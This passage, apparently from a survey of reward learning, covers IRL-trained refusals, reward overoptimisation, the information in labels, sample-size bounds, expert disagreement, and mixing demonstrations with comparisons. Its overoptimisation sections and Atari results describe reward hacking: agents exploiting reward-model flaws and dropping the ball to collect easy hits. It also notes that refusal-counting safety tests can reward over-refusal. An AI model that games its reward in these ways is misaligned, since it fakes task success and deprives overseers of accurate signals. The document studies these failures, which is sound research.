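In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Cheng, Ma and colleagues use demonstrations to teach language models to refuse harmful requests. They collected 1,000 requests in each of seven categories, such as insults and physical harm, and had the language model itself write the refusals. For each category, they trained a reward model to score these refusals above the language model's ordinary answers.

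They then ran GRPO with each advantage multiplied by a weight for the prompt. The weight is larger when the model's answer differs more from the refusal and when the reward model scores the two further apart. All answers to a prompt share the same weight, so it changes how much the prompt contributes to training but not which answer is best. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the part of the weight that depends on them stays between about 0.7 and 1.5.

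On StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 after GRPO with an ordinary reward model, 0.89 with the seven reward models learned from refusals, and 0.94 when the weights were added. Qwen-2-7B scored 0.52, 0.60 and 0.88. Switching from the ordinary reward model to the seven also changed the training data, so the gain from that switch cannot be attributed to IRL alone. Three of the four safety tests count refusals, so a model that refuses too readily would score well on them. Scores on mathematics and factual questions did not fall, but these tests do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

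### Overoptimisation

A reward model can score nearly every answer correctly and still be a poor objective. Suppose a language model writes several answers and we keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For 99% of answers, the score equals the true quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. The other 1% are worthless but score 10 because of a flaw in the reward model.

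| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting answers by their reward score improves them at first, but heavy selection favors answers that score well because of the reward model's flaws. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way by making high-scoring answers more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger reward model used as a stand-in for the truth. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, typical symptoms are repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style. R-AIRL had the same problem in some runs, where the learned reward rose without a lasting gain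 in accuracy. This happened more often when the reward was denser.

The shaping theorem does not protect against errors in the learned reward. If a worthless answer scores highest under the learned reward, it still scores highest after potential-based shaping. Shaping may even help the model find the flaw sooner, because it makes the reward easier to learn from.

The usual defence is the drift penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose an answer that exploits a flaw starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 10 points more than all the others. Its probability rises to about 2% with β = 1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.5. A strong penalty would prevent this but also limit real improvements.

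*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also objects that the penalty limits the damage without repairing the reward. It points to large training runs that succeeded without a penalty. Those runs trained models to reason and used rules to check the answers, so they are weak evidence that a learned reward is safe without a penalty.

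*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests an alternative to a drift penalty. It penalises large gradients, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. With weak reward models, this worked much better than a drift penalty. With the strongest, it did slightly worse than a drift penalty that periodically reset its reference point to the current model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that designers need both a limit on drift and a better reward.

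Another precaution is to bound the reward so that one extreme score cannot dominate training. R-AIRL clips its token rewards, but clipping did not improve accuracy in tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 52% to 58% with various limits and 58% with none. GRPO may already provide most of the protection against extreme scores. If one answer in a group of eight scores higher than seven equal ones, its advantage is about 2.6 whether it leads by 10 points or by 1,000. Bounds do not stop the model from learning an exploit, because an answer that uses the exploit still gets the highest advantage in its group.

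Averaging several reward models reduces errors unique to one model, but not errors they share. *IR³* (2026) tries to remove errors directly. It uses IRL to reconstruct the reward behind a trained model's behaviour and separates the part that encourages exploits. Designers can then retrain the model without that part, subtract it as a penalty or cap it. The method depends on distinguishing exploits from real improvements.

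Updating the reward model during training deals with exploits as they appear. For example, Wiliński and colleagues kept answers from growing ever longer by refitting their classifier. R-AIRL updates its classifier three times for every update of the language model. R-AIRL and joint training also store earlier answers, so that training on new exploits does not make the classifier or critic worse at detecting old ones. When Cai and colleagues removed the stored answers, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with SFT.

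Refreshing a reward model learned from demonstrations requires no further human work, because the expert's answers stay the same and the language model supplies the new negative examples. If the reward model learns from human comparisons instead, people need to judge the new answers.

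## How much data reward learning needs, and what it costs in specialised fields

The cost of human data depends on how many labels a method needs, what each one costs and how many people can provide them. Christiano and colleagues' 5,000 comparisons took a few seconds each and cost about $36 at the minimum wage. If each comparison instead took a doctor five minutes at $150 an hour, the total would be $62,500, because the wage is about 20 times higher and each comparison takes more than 80 times as long. The work would also take 417 hours, so ten doctors who can each spare two hours a week would need almost five months. Higher pay would not shorten that if no other doctors were available.

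### Bits per label

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, and exactly one bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand. In a demonstration, the expert chooses one course of action from everything they could have done. With 1,024 options, a demonstration carries at most ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

Ten comparisons still cannot replace that demonstration. Ten yes-or-no answers single out one option in 1,024 only if each answer rules out half of the remaining options. If the options' rewards are unrelated, a comparison rules out only the loser, so finding the best option takes 1,023 comparisons. Learning from comparisons is practical because rewards are related. For example, a judge who prefers a polite answer to a rude one also gives evidence about every other polite answer.

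Mistakes reduce the information in both kinds of label. The table assumes that every option was equally likely beforehand to be the best, and that a mistaken demonstrator is equally likely to pick any of the other 1,023.

| How often the person picks the best option | Bits in a comparison | Bits in a demonstration from 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 6.7 |
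| 50% | 0 | 4.0 |

A demonstrator who is wrong half the time still provides four bits of information, because the wrong choices are spread across many options while the right one keeps recurring. Real mistakes are less spread out, because experts may share bad habits.

The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If one answer in each pair was better and the contractors erred independently, each was right about 84% of the time, and each comparison provided about 0.36 bits of information. Three judges with that error rate provide 0.70 bits in total if they answer the same question and 1.07 if they answer different ones. Spreading judges over more questions therefore yields more information from the same number of judgements, although a designer needs some overlap to measure how often judges disagree.

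A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison but yield less per hour because it takes longer to produce. If a comparison takes four seconds and carries a third of a bit, a flawless ten-bit demonstration carries as much information as 30 comparisons, which take two minutes to judge. If the demonstration takes longer than two minutes, comparisons yield more information per hour.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that a single preference conveys little information, and they ask for ratings instead. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. But they report that low ratings dominate early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly. If 90% of ratings are "very bad" and the rest are spread evenly over the other four grades, a rating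 carries at most 0.67 bits, less than a well-chosen comparison.

Labels also add less information when the learner can already predict them. A comparison whose outcome the reward model can correctly predict with 99% confidence provides at most 0.08 bits. Similarly, the hundredth recording of the same commute adds little to the first 99. Many of the bits in a demonstration describe choices that don't affect the reward, such as which of two synonyms a writer used.

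### Two sample-size bounds

A sample-size bound states how many labels are enough for a given accuracy under given assumptions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove one for comparisons and one for maximum-entropy IRL. Both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose according to the softmax formula. For comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights after n labels is at most

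C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)],

where C is a constant. This leaves out a correction term, which one can drop when the comparisons cover every feature.

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number of options does not appear in the formula, because the judge's answers have to determine only d weights. At 95% confidence, a reward with 700 features needs about 70 times as many comparisons as one with seven. γ is small when some options could be far better than others. The judge will almost certainly choose the better of two such options, so the choice gives little evidence about how much better it is. In the bound, raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 3 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 19.

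The bound measures error only in directions that the comparisons cover. If no two answers in the dataset differ in tone, the weight on tone could be anything. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. If the learner instead lowers each option's score by an amount that is larger when the comparisons cover that option less, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. They see the drift penalty in language-model training as a rough version of this adjustment.

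Their bound for IRL has the same form, except that it multiplies d + log(1/δ) by the square of the number of trajectories the expert could have chosen. With 1,024 trajectories, this extra factor is about a million. The bound assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the learner can sum over all the trajectories exactly. It gives a number of labels that is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so it doesn't show that a demonstration is worth only a millionth of a comparison. Zhu and colleagues expect that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could reduce the factor.

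Other bounds for IRL concern a different kind of data, observations of where each action leads. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the expert's policy as known and find that, for n states and k actions, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk) is enough. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number must grow at least as fast as n log n. With 100 states and four actions, these expressions come to about 60,000 and 460, before multiplying by unknown constants. That gap is too wide for the bounds to be of much use in planning how many demonstrations to collect, but the practical lesson is that a simpler reward needs less data.

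Zhu and colleagues' framework also covers rankings. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries up to 18.5 bits of information. Ouyang and colleagues split such a ranking into 36 pairs, but these contain overlapping information, since a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. With enough data, fitting the ranking as a whole gives more accurate weights than fitting the pairs, and in simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. However, people can't rank very long lists reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven options.

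### Reusing experience and choosing questions

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) became a standard method for reducing the number of human labels needed. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) used it as the state of the art. PEBBLE gives the agent a bonus for exploring before any feedback arrives, so that the first clips a person sees differ enough to be worth comparing. It also stores the agent's past steps and recalculates all their rewards whenever the reward model changes. If 50 new comparisons correct the model, the agent can learn from 100,000 old steps under the corrected reward without repeating any of them. This mainly reduces the amount of practice the agent needs, but it also reduces the number of labels, because the agent improves sooner and people spend less time comparing bad attempts. Luu and colleagues still recalculate their stored rewards in this way.

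A designer can also choose which pairs to ask about. Sun and van der Schaar describe two simple, opposing rules. One picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is least certain, and the other picks those with the largest predicted difference in reward, on the theory that judges answer them more reliably. A third rule picks pairs with high Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If the options differ in a single feature, a comparison contributes information equal to p(1 − p) times the square of that difference, where p is the predicted probability of one answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the best pairs by this rule differ a lot in their features but little in their predicted reward.

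An average prediction of 50% can still be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the models behind it agree. Suppose a designer trains several reward models on the same comparisons. For one pair of answers, they all predict 50%. For another, half predict 90% and half predict 10%, so the average is also 50%. A judgment on the second pair provides 0.53 bits of information about which models are right, while a judgment on the first provides none, because all the models predict that judges will split evenly.

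Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used this distinction to train a language model with nine billion parameters. Their reward model has 100 small add-on networks that give slightly different scores. The language model generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the method requests feedback on the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

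The method also updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, so that later questions are about the current model's answers. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000, where all the comparisons involve answers from the original model. They project that a million comparisons would match a billion with ordinary RLHF, but this projection extends the fitted curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the most data they tested.

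A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, replaced human judges in these experiments. It chose between answers at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so its mistakes had exactly the pattern that the method assumes. The same model decided which answers were better in the final test. The tenfold saving is good evidence that well-chosen questions help when this assumption holds. Collecting 20,000 comparisons from people in batches of 64 would also take more than 300 rounds of questions with training in between, and specialists may find it hard to be available for each one.

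An agent that will never give either of two bad answers doesn't need to know which is worse. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore direct questions towards the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. They prove a limit on the total reward lost while learning in a simplified setting with a fixed list of options. At one setting of their method, the limit on the average loss per question is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes eight times as many questions.

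### When doctors disagree

In medicine, expert labels can be noisy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions. Usually two physicians independently judged whether an answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

This is more disagreement than it may seem. Physicians gave a pass 77% of the time, so two people passing answers at random at that rate would agree in 65% of cases. The physicians agreed in 77.5%, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Experts also disagree in work that doesn't involve judging AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed in 75.3% of cases overall but in only 48% of borderline ones.

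Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case, how each physician responded to it, and chance.

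Giving judges clearer questions, with details such as the patient's age or current medication, might help more. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question left out context or was ambiguous as when it was clear, but they were no higher when the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. The reduction in disagreement may be small, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

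Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the same grades, but a weaker version remained when they left out the grades for the case in question. Methods that select which questions specialists are given tend to pick close calls, where specialists' judgements may be noisiest. If so, these methods would save fewer labels with specialists than they do with a simulated judge.

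Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

### Judges who know part of the subject

A heart specialist may be a reliable judge of advice about chest pain but not about rashes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman model this by letting β, the judge's reliability in the softmax formula, depend on both the judge and the question. Suppose two options differ in reward by 3. A judge with β = 1 picks the better one 95% of the time, and a judge with β = 0.1 picks it 57% of the time. Their answers carry 0.72 and 0.016 bits of information, so an answer from the first judge is about 45 times as informative.

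Standard RLHF treats all answers alike. To measure the harm this does, Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained PEBBLE on two simulated control tasks, using four artificial judges who were each competent in a different region of the task. In one condition, a random judge answered each question. In the others, each question went to the judge with the highest β for that question. They also varied the method for choosing clips. The table gives the average final score over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

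| Choice of judge | Choice of clips | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree about them | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most competent | Reward models disagree about them | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most competent | Similar to each other | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most competent | Similar, but reward models disagree | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Pairing similar clips can help because there may be no one qualified to compare clips from different fields. Comparing a heart treatment with a skin treatment, for example, requires someone who knows both fields. But two very similar clips may give the judge little basis for choosing, which could explain why similar clips alone scored lower in the balancing task.

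Asking the right judge more than tripled the score for walking. The gain in the balancing task is less certain because results varied a lot between runs. Both gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since the program was given every judge's exact competence on every question. A real system would have to estimate competence from the judges' answers, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman found difficult in preliminary attempts. Professional qualifications are a rough substitute, but relying on them leaves fewer people to answer each question.

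### Seven features and 940 comparisons

Experts can also save labels by saying in advance what matters. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, did this for summaries of product reviews. They worked with experts from an e-commerce platform to choose seven qualities of a good summary:

- coverage of the product's aspects
- coverage of the reviewers' opinions
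- faithfulness to those opinions
- conciseness
- relevance
- freedom from invented content
- correct language

An existing language model scores each summary on these qualities, and a small neural network combines the seven scores into one reward. Only this network learns from human comparisons. The bound for comparisons suggests that this should help, because it grows with the number of features, but it strictly applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of features.

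Three researchers who had published on opinion summarisation made 940 comparisons. Their agreement was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nath and colleagues then trained a summariser on the learned reward, and three other researchers with similar experience ranked its summaries of reviews for 32 products against those of other systems.

| Other system | Experts preferred the full method | Experts preferred the other system |
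|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | 68% | 25% |
| Training on example summaries only | 56% | 28% |
| Reward model trained on summaries an AI wrote to be good, slightly bad or very bad | 56% | 28% |
| Plain average of the seven scores as the reward | 46% | 31% |

The last row shows most directly what the 940 comparisons added, because the plain average needs no comparisons. Learning how to combine the scores seems to help, but 46% to 31% of 32 products is a difference of about five products. When GPT-4 judged the same set, the result was 46% to 44%, and on a larger set of 147 products it was 54% to 30%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing the features.

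Nath and colleagues say that their method needs 21 times less preference data, based on comparing their 940 labels with the smallest public preference dataset, which has about 20,000 and concerns a different task. They did not train an ordinary reward model on summaries, so nobody knows how many comparisons it would have needed. They did run DPO, which has no separate reward model, on the same 940 comparisons. It scored 15.0 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 19.2 for the full method and 18.1 for training on examples alone. This supports the view that 940 comparisons are too few without the features, at least for DPO.

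But the reward can't reflect any quality that the experts left out, no matter how many comparisons they make. The approach also depends on a language model that can score the features. A model may be able to score conciseness, but one that could reliably score the safety of a treatment plan would already have much of the expertise that the designer was trying to collect.

### Which data is scarcer

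Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations or comparisons are harder to get. Sun and van der Schaar wrote in July 2025 that asking users to write ideal responses at scale is "prohibitively expensive and cognitively demanding", and that people are often better at choosing between answers than at writing them. A few months later, van der Schaar co-wrote *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced R-AIRL and called expert demonstrations "comparatively easy to obtain".

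The two statements are compatible because they compare different things. Sun and van der Schaar discuss chatbot users, who would have to write each ideal answer themselves. The R-AIRL paper compares demonstrations with automatic checkers and with labels for each step of a solution. It does not address whether demonstrations are easier to get than comparisons, and it counts solutions by powerful language models as expert demonstrations. Doctors checked the quality of the medical solutions, so each demonstration took them the time needed to read a solution rather than write one.

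Other papers contradict each other more directly. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, say that data for IRL is easier to collect than preferences, without giving figures. Luu and colleagues say that good demonstrations are expensive and labour-intensive and that feedback typically takes less effort. Zeng and colleagues are writing about language models, for which people have already published vast amounts of expert text. Luu and colleagues train agents to control robots and carry out household tasks in simulation. People do such tasks every day, but they don't record the commands that a robot's motors would need.

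The amount and cost of the data that reward learning needs in a field depend largely on whether experts leave usable records in the course of their work and whether people without their training can judge the result.

| | Non-experts can judge the result | Only experts can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts leave usable records | Both are cheap, as with taxi routes | Demonstrations are cheaper, as with legal drafting |
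| Experts leave no usable records | Comparisons are cheaper, as with a robot's backflip | Both are scarce, as with a robot learning a new surgical procedure |

A usable record shows the situation the expert faced and what the expert did, in a form that the learner can reproduce. The GPS traces from Pittsburgh's taxis met this condition, and the drivers produced them just by working. A contract meets it only if the lawyer's instructions are on file too. A hospital's records may show which drug a doctor prescribed but leave out what the doctor noticed about the patient. A video of an operation shows the surgeon's hands but not the forces they applied. Privacy rules may also block access to an otherwise usable record.

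Where no records exist, people have to create the data. Suppose a person steers a robot arm through a one-minute task and then spends another minute putting the objects back. A thousand demonstrations take 33 hours on one robot, and a second operator saves time only if there is a second robot. Comparing a thousand pairs of ten-second clips takes under six hours, and any number of people can share the work without a robot. The robot still has to produce the clips, but it does so while practising, which reinforcement learning requires anyway. This advantage shrinks if only surgeons can judge the clips, because the same few people must supply either kind of data.

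The balance can also change during training. A hospital with a million prescriptions on file has plenty of demonstrations of ordinary practice. But if an agent starts to propose doses that no doctor would prescribe, the files contain no examples of those doses or their effects, so a doctor has to judge them.

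## Using demonstrations and feedback together

A hospital with a million prescriptions on file and a few doctors who can judge new doses can train one reward model on both, using the prescriptions as demonstrations and the doctors' judgments as comparisons. Demonstrations quickly narrow the possible rewards, and comparisons can then correct what the model learned from the expert's poor decisions.

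For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures how large a range of weights still fits a given number of labels. Averaged over 100 random samples, demonstrations left the smallest range at every number of labels tested, and comparisons came close only at about 15 to 20 labels. This calculation assumes every label is correct, so it ignores the harm a poor demonstration can do.

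*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) gives two reasons to distrust demonstrations in robotics. A keyboard or joystick often controls fewer movements than a robot arm can make, so people struggle to show what they want. People may also not want a machine to behave as they do. One study it cites found that people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they did.

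### A demonstration, then questions

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts with demonstrations and then asks the person to compare trajectories. It keeps a probability for every possible set of reward weights. After each demonstration or comparison, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance of seeing that evidence under those weights and then rescaling them so they add up to 1.

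Suppose a robot arm should reach a goal without touching a block, and there are three candidate rewards. The first gives 4 for reaching the goal, the second gives 4 for avoiding the block, and the third gives 4 for reaching the goal and 2 for avoiding the block. There are four possible trajectories, since the arm can reach the goal or stop short, and can avoid the block or touch it. The third reward is the true one, but the person has trouble with the controls and gives a demonstration in which the arm avoids the block but stops short of the goal. With β = 0.5 for demonstrations, that trajectory has a probability of 0.06 under the first reward, 0.44 under the second and 0.09 under the third. The person then makes two comparisons, with β = 1.

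| Latest evidence | Goal only | Keeping clear only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Demonstration: keeps clear, stops short | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Prefers reaching the goal and brushing the block to stopping short and keeping clear | 41% | 6% | 54% |
| Prefers reaching the goal and keeping clear to reaching it and brushing the block | 28% | 7% | 65% |

The demonstration favours the wrong reward, but one comparison is enough to correct this, because a person who cared only about the block would make that choice just 2% of the time. The demonstration still helped, because without it the goal-only reward would have been ahead after the first comparison, by 52% to 47%.

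DemPref simplifies the first update by leaving out the sum over other trajectories, which is the most demanding computation in IRL. It multiplies each reward's probability by exp(β w·Φ), where w is the vector of weights and Φ is the demonstration's feature totals. However, a demonstration then counts in favour of any feature it contains, even one that every possible trajectory shares.

In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 questions got as close to the true weights as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations in that task.

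They also tested a version that keeps the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This helped most when the first demonstration was poor. In the landing task, 10 questions with the third option then worked as well as about 20 without it. When the demonstration was good, they worked as well as about 15.

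In an experiment with a real seven-jointed arm, 15 people each trained the robot in two ways, using IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. They then watched both versions reach for a goal in a changed layout. Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref as a training method, and both differences were statistically significant. The IRL robot often did not try to reach the goal because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, as in the second row of the table. The experiment shows the value of adding questions to demonstrations, but nobody trained the arm with questions alone, so it did not test the value of adding demonstrations to questions.

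### Choosing the order and the questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, argue that demonstrations should come before the robot asks questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that already has it can choose better questions. In simulations of four tasks, this order was slightly but consistently better. This reasoning depends on the expert giving the same demonstration in either case. If the expert could first see what the robot gets wrong, a later demonstration of that part might be more useful.

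They also replaced DemPref's rule for choosing questions. The old rule selected only for answers that the robot could not predict, so it could pick two identical trajectories. The new rule also requires questions that the person should find easy to answer. In tests with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants rated the new questions significantly easier.

### Atari games

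A year before DemPref, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the two kinds of data on a larger scale in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent first learned to imitate a professional game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own clips, while a second training term kept pushing it towards the tester's actions. In some runs, a program added comparisons by labelling the tester's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

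Demonstrations mattered most in games that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. People can only compare what the agent does, and if it never finds a reward, they have little to choose between. Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero and Q*bert. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

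In the other five games, the demonstrations brought no significant benefit. In the racing game Enduro, where the tester averaged 641 points, they lowered the agents' scores from about 1,600 to about 1,200. Gradually removing the pressure to imitate raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in games that depended on the demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons lowered scores because the tester never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

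Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the game's score. When contractors made the comparisons instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors got between 5% and 10% of the comparisons wrong, but some of the harm came from deliberate choices. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

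Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed. These were the three games added because they are hard to explore. The reward models had learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons, so combining the two did not prevent overoptimisation. The original agents had avoided lasting exploits because new comparisons kept arriving during training.

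### Mixtures at equal budgets

A mixture of demonstrations and feedback can look better than either source alone just because it contains more data. Brown and colleagues controlled for this when they tested LEOPARD, their 2025 method that treats a demonstration as preferable to the agent's own behaviour. LEOPARD can also use recordings of failures and rankings of the demonstrations, treating each demonstration as preferable to everything ranked below it.

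The experiments first established how many comparisons alone, or successful demonstrations alone, were enough for moderately good performance. A mixture of the two then used half of each amount. The table gives average final scores over 16 runs on two simulated walking robots and two simpler tasks.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
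| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

The mixture of comparisons and successful demonstrations beat comparisons alone on all four tasks, but beat demonstrations alone on only two. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference is in Cliff Walking, where comparisons alone failed. Replacing some successful demonstrations with failed ones lowered the score on three tasks. The failed demonstrations came from agents trained to minimize reward, so this result may not apply to human failures, which often come close to success.

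How a designer combines demonstrations and comparisons can matter more than whether to combine them. The usual approach is to train the reward model on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. With half of each, its best version scored 1,540 on Half Cheetah and −766 on Ant. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method with demonstrations alone scored 1,790 and 1,780, and also did better on the other two tasks. LEOPARD trains on both kinds of data throughout, so later comparisons don't erase what the reward model learned from the demonstrations. It also had the demonstrations' rankings, which the usual approach cannot use.

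MAVRL, a 2026 method by Baur and colleagues, learns a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. One neural network estimates the reward for each state and action, along with its uncertainty, and a second estimates Q-values. Training adjusts both networks to make all the feedback likely and to keep the rewards and Q-values consistent. The designer must specify how reliable each type of feedback is, but does not have to set weights for them.

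In the main experiment, adding a type of feedback also added data. In a second experiment, every combination had the same total number of labels (256 for Lunar Lander and 64 for the other tasks). A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | Demonstrations and ratings | All four types | All four types, with more data |
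|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 67.5 | 99.1 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 70.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 94.0 | 101.4 | 112.4 | 93.5 |

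At equal budgets, demonstrations and comparisons together beat the better of the two alone in only one task, the grid with a cliff, and by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Most of the advantage of using all four feedback types on the grids disappeared once the amount of data was equal. Demonstrations with ratings did much better on two of the grids, which is the best evidence here that feedback types complement each other. Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

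To choose how to divide each budget, Baur and colleagues ran 125 to 200 trials and scored the resulting agents on the true reward. A designer who needs to learn the reward could not score agents this way, and a poor division might remove the benefit of mixing.

A learner may also misjudge the quality of its data. In one test, the answers to comparisons were nearly random, but the learner assumed they were reliable. On the sparse grid, its score fell from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone, but only from 100 to 90 with all four types of feedback, because the other types compensated. When the demonstrations were nearly random instead, the score with all four types fell to 50 on the sparse grid and 38 on the grid with a cliff.

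Comparisons can therefore make up for an expert's limits only if the learner does not rely too heavily on the expert. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues cautiously set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a difference in reward counted 50 times less in a demonstration than in a comparison.

### Labels or minutes

Whether mixing feedback types saves expert time is still largely untested. None of these experiments compared mixed feedback with a single type when people had a fixed amount of time to give it. Brown et al. and Baur et al. used only simulated feedback. Baur et al. also counted a whole demonstration as one label, the same as a comparison of two short clips, which favours demonstrations if they take longer to give.

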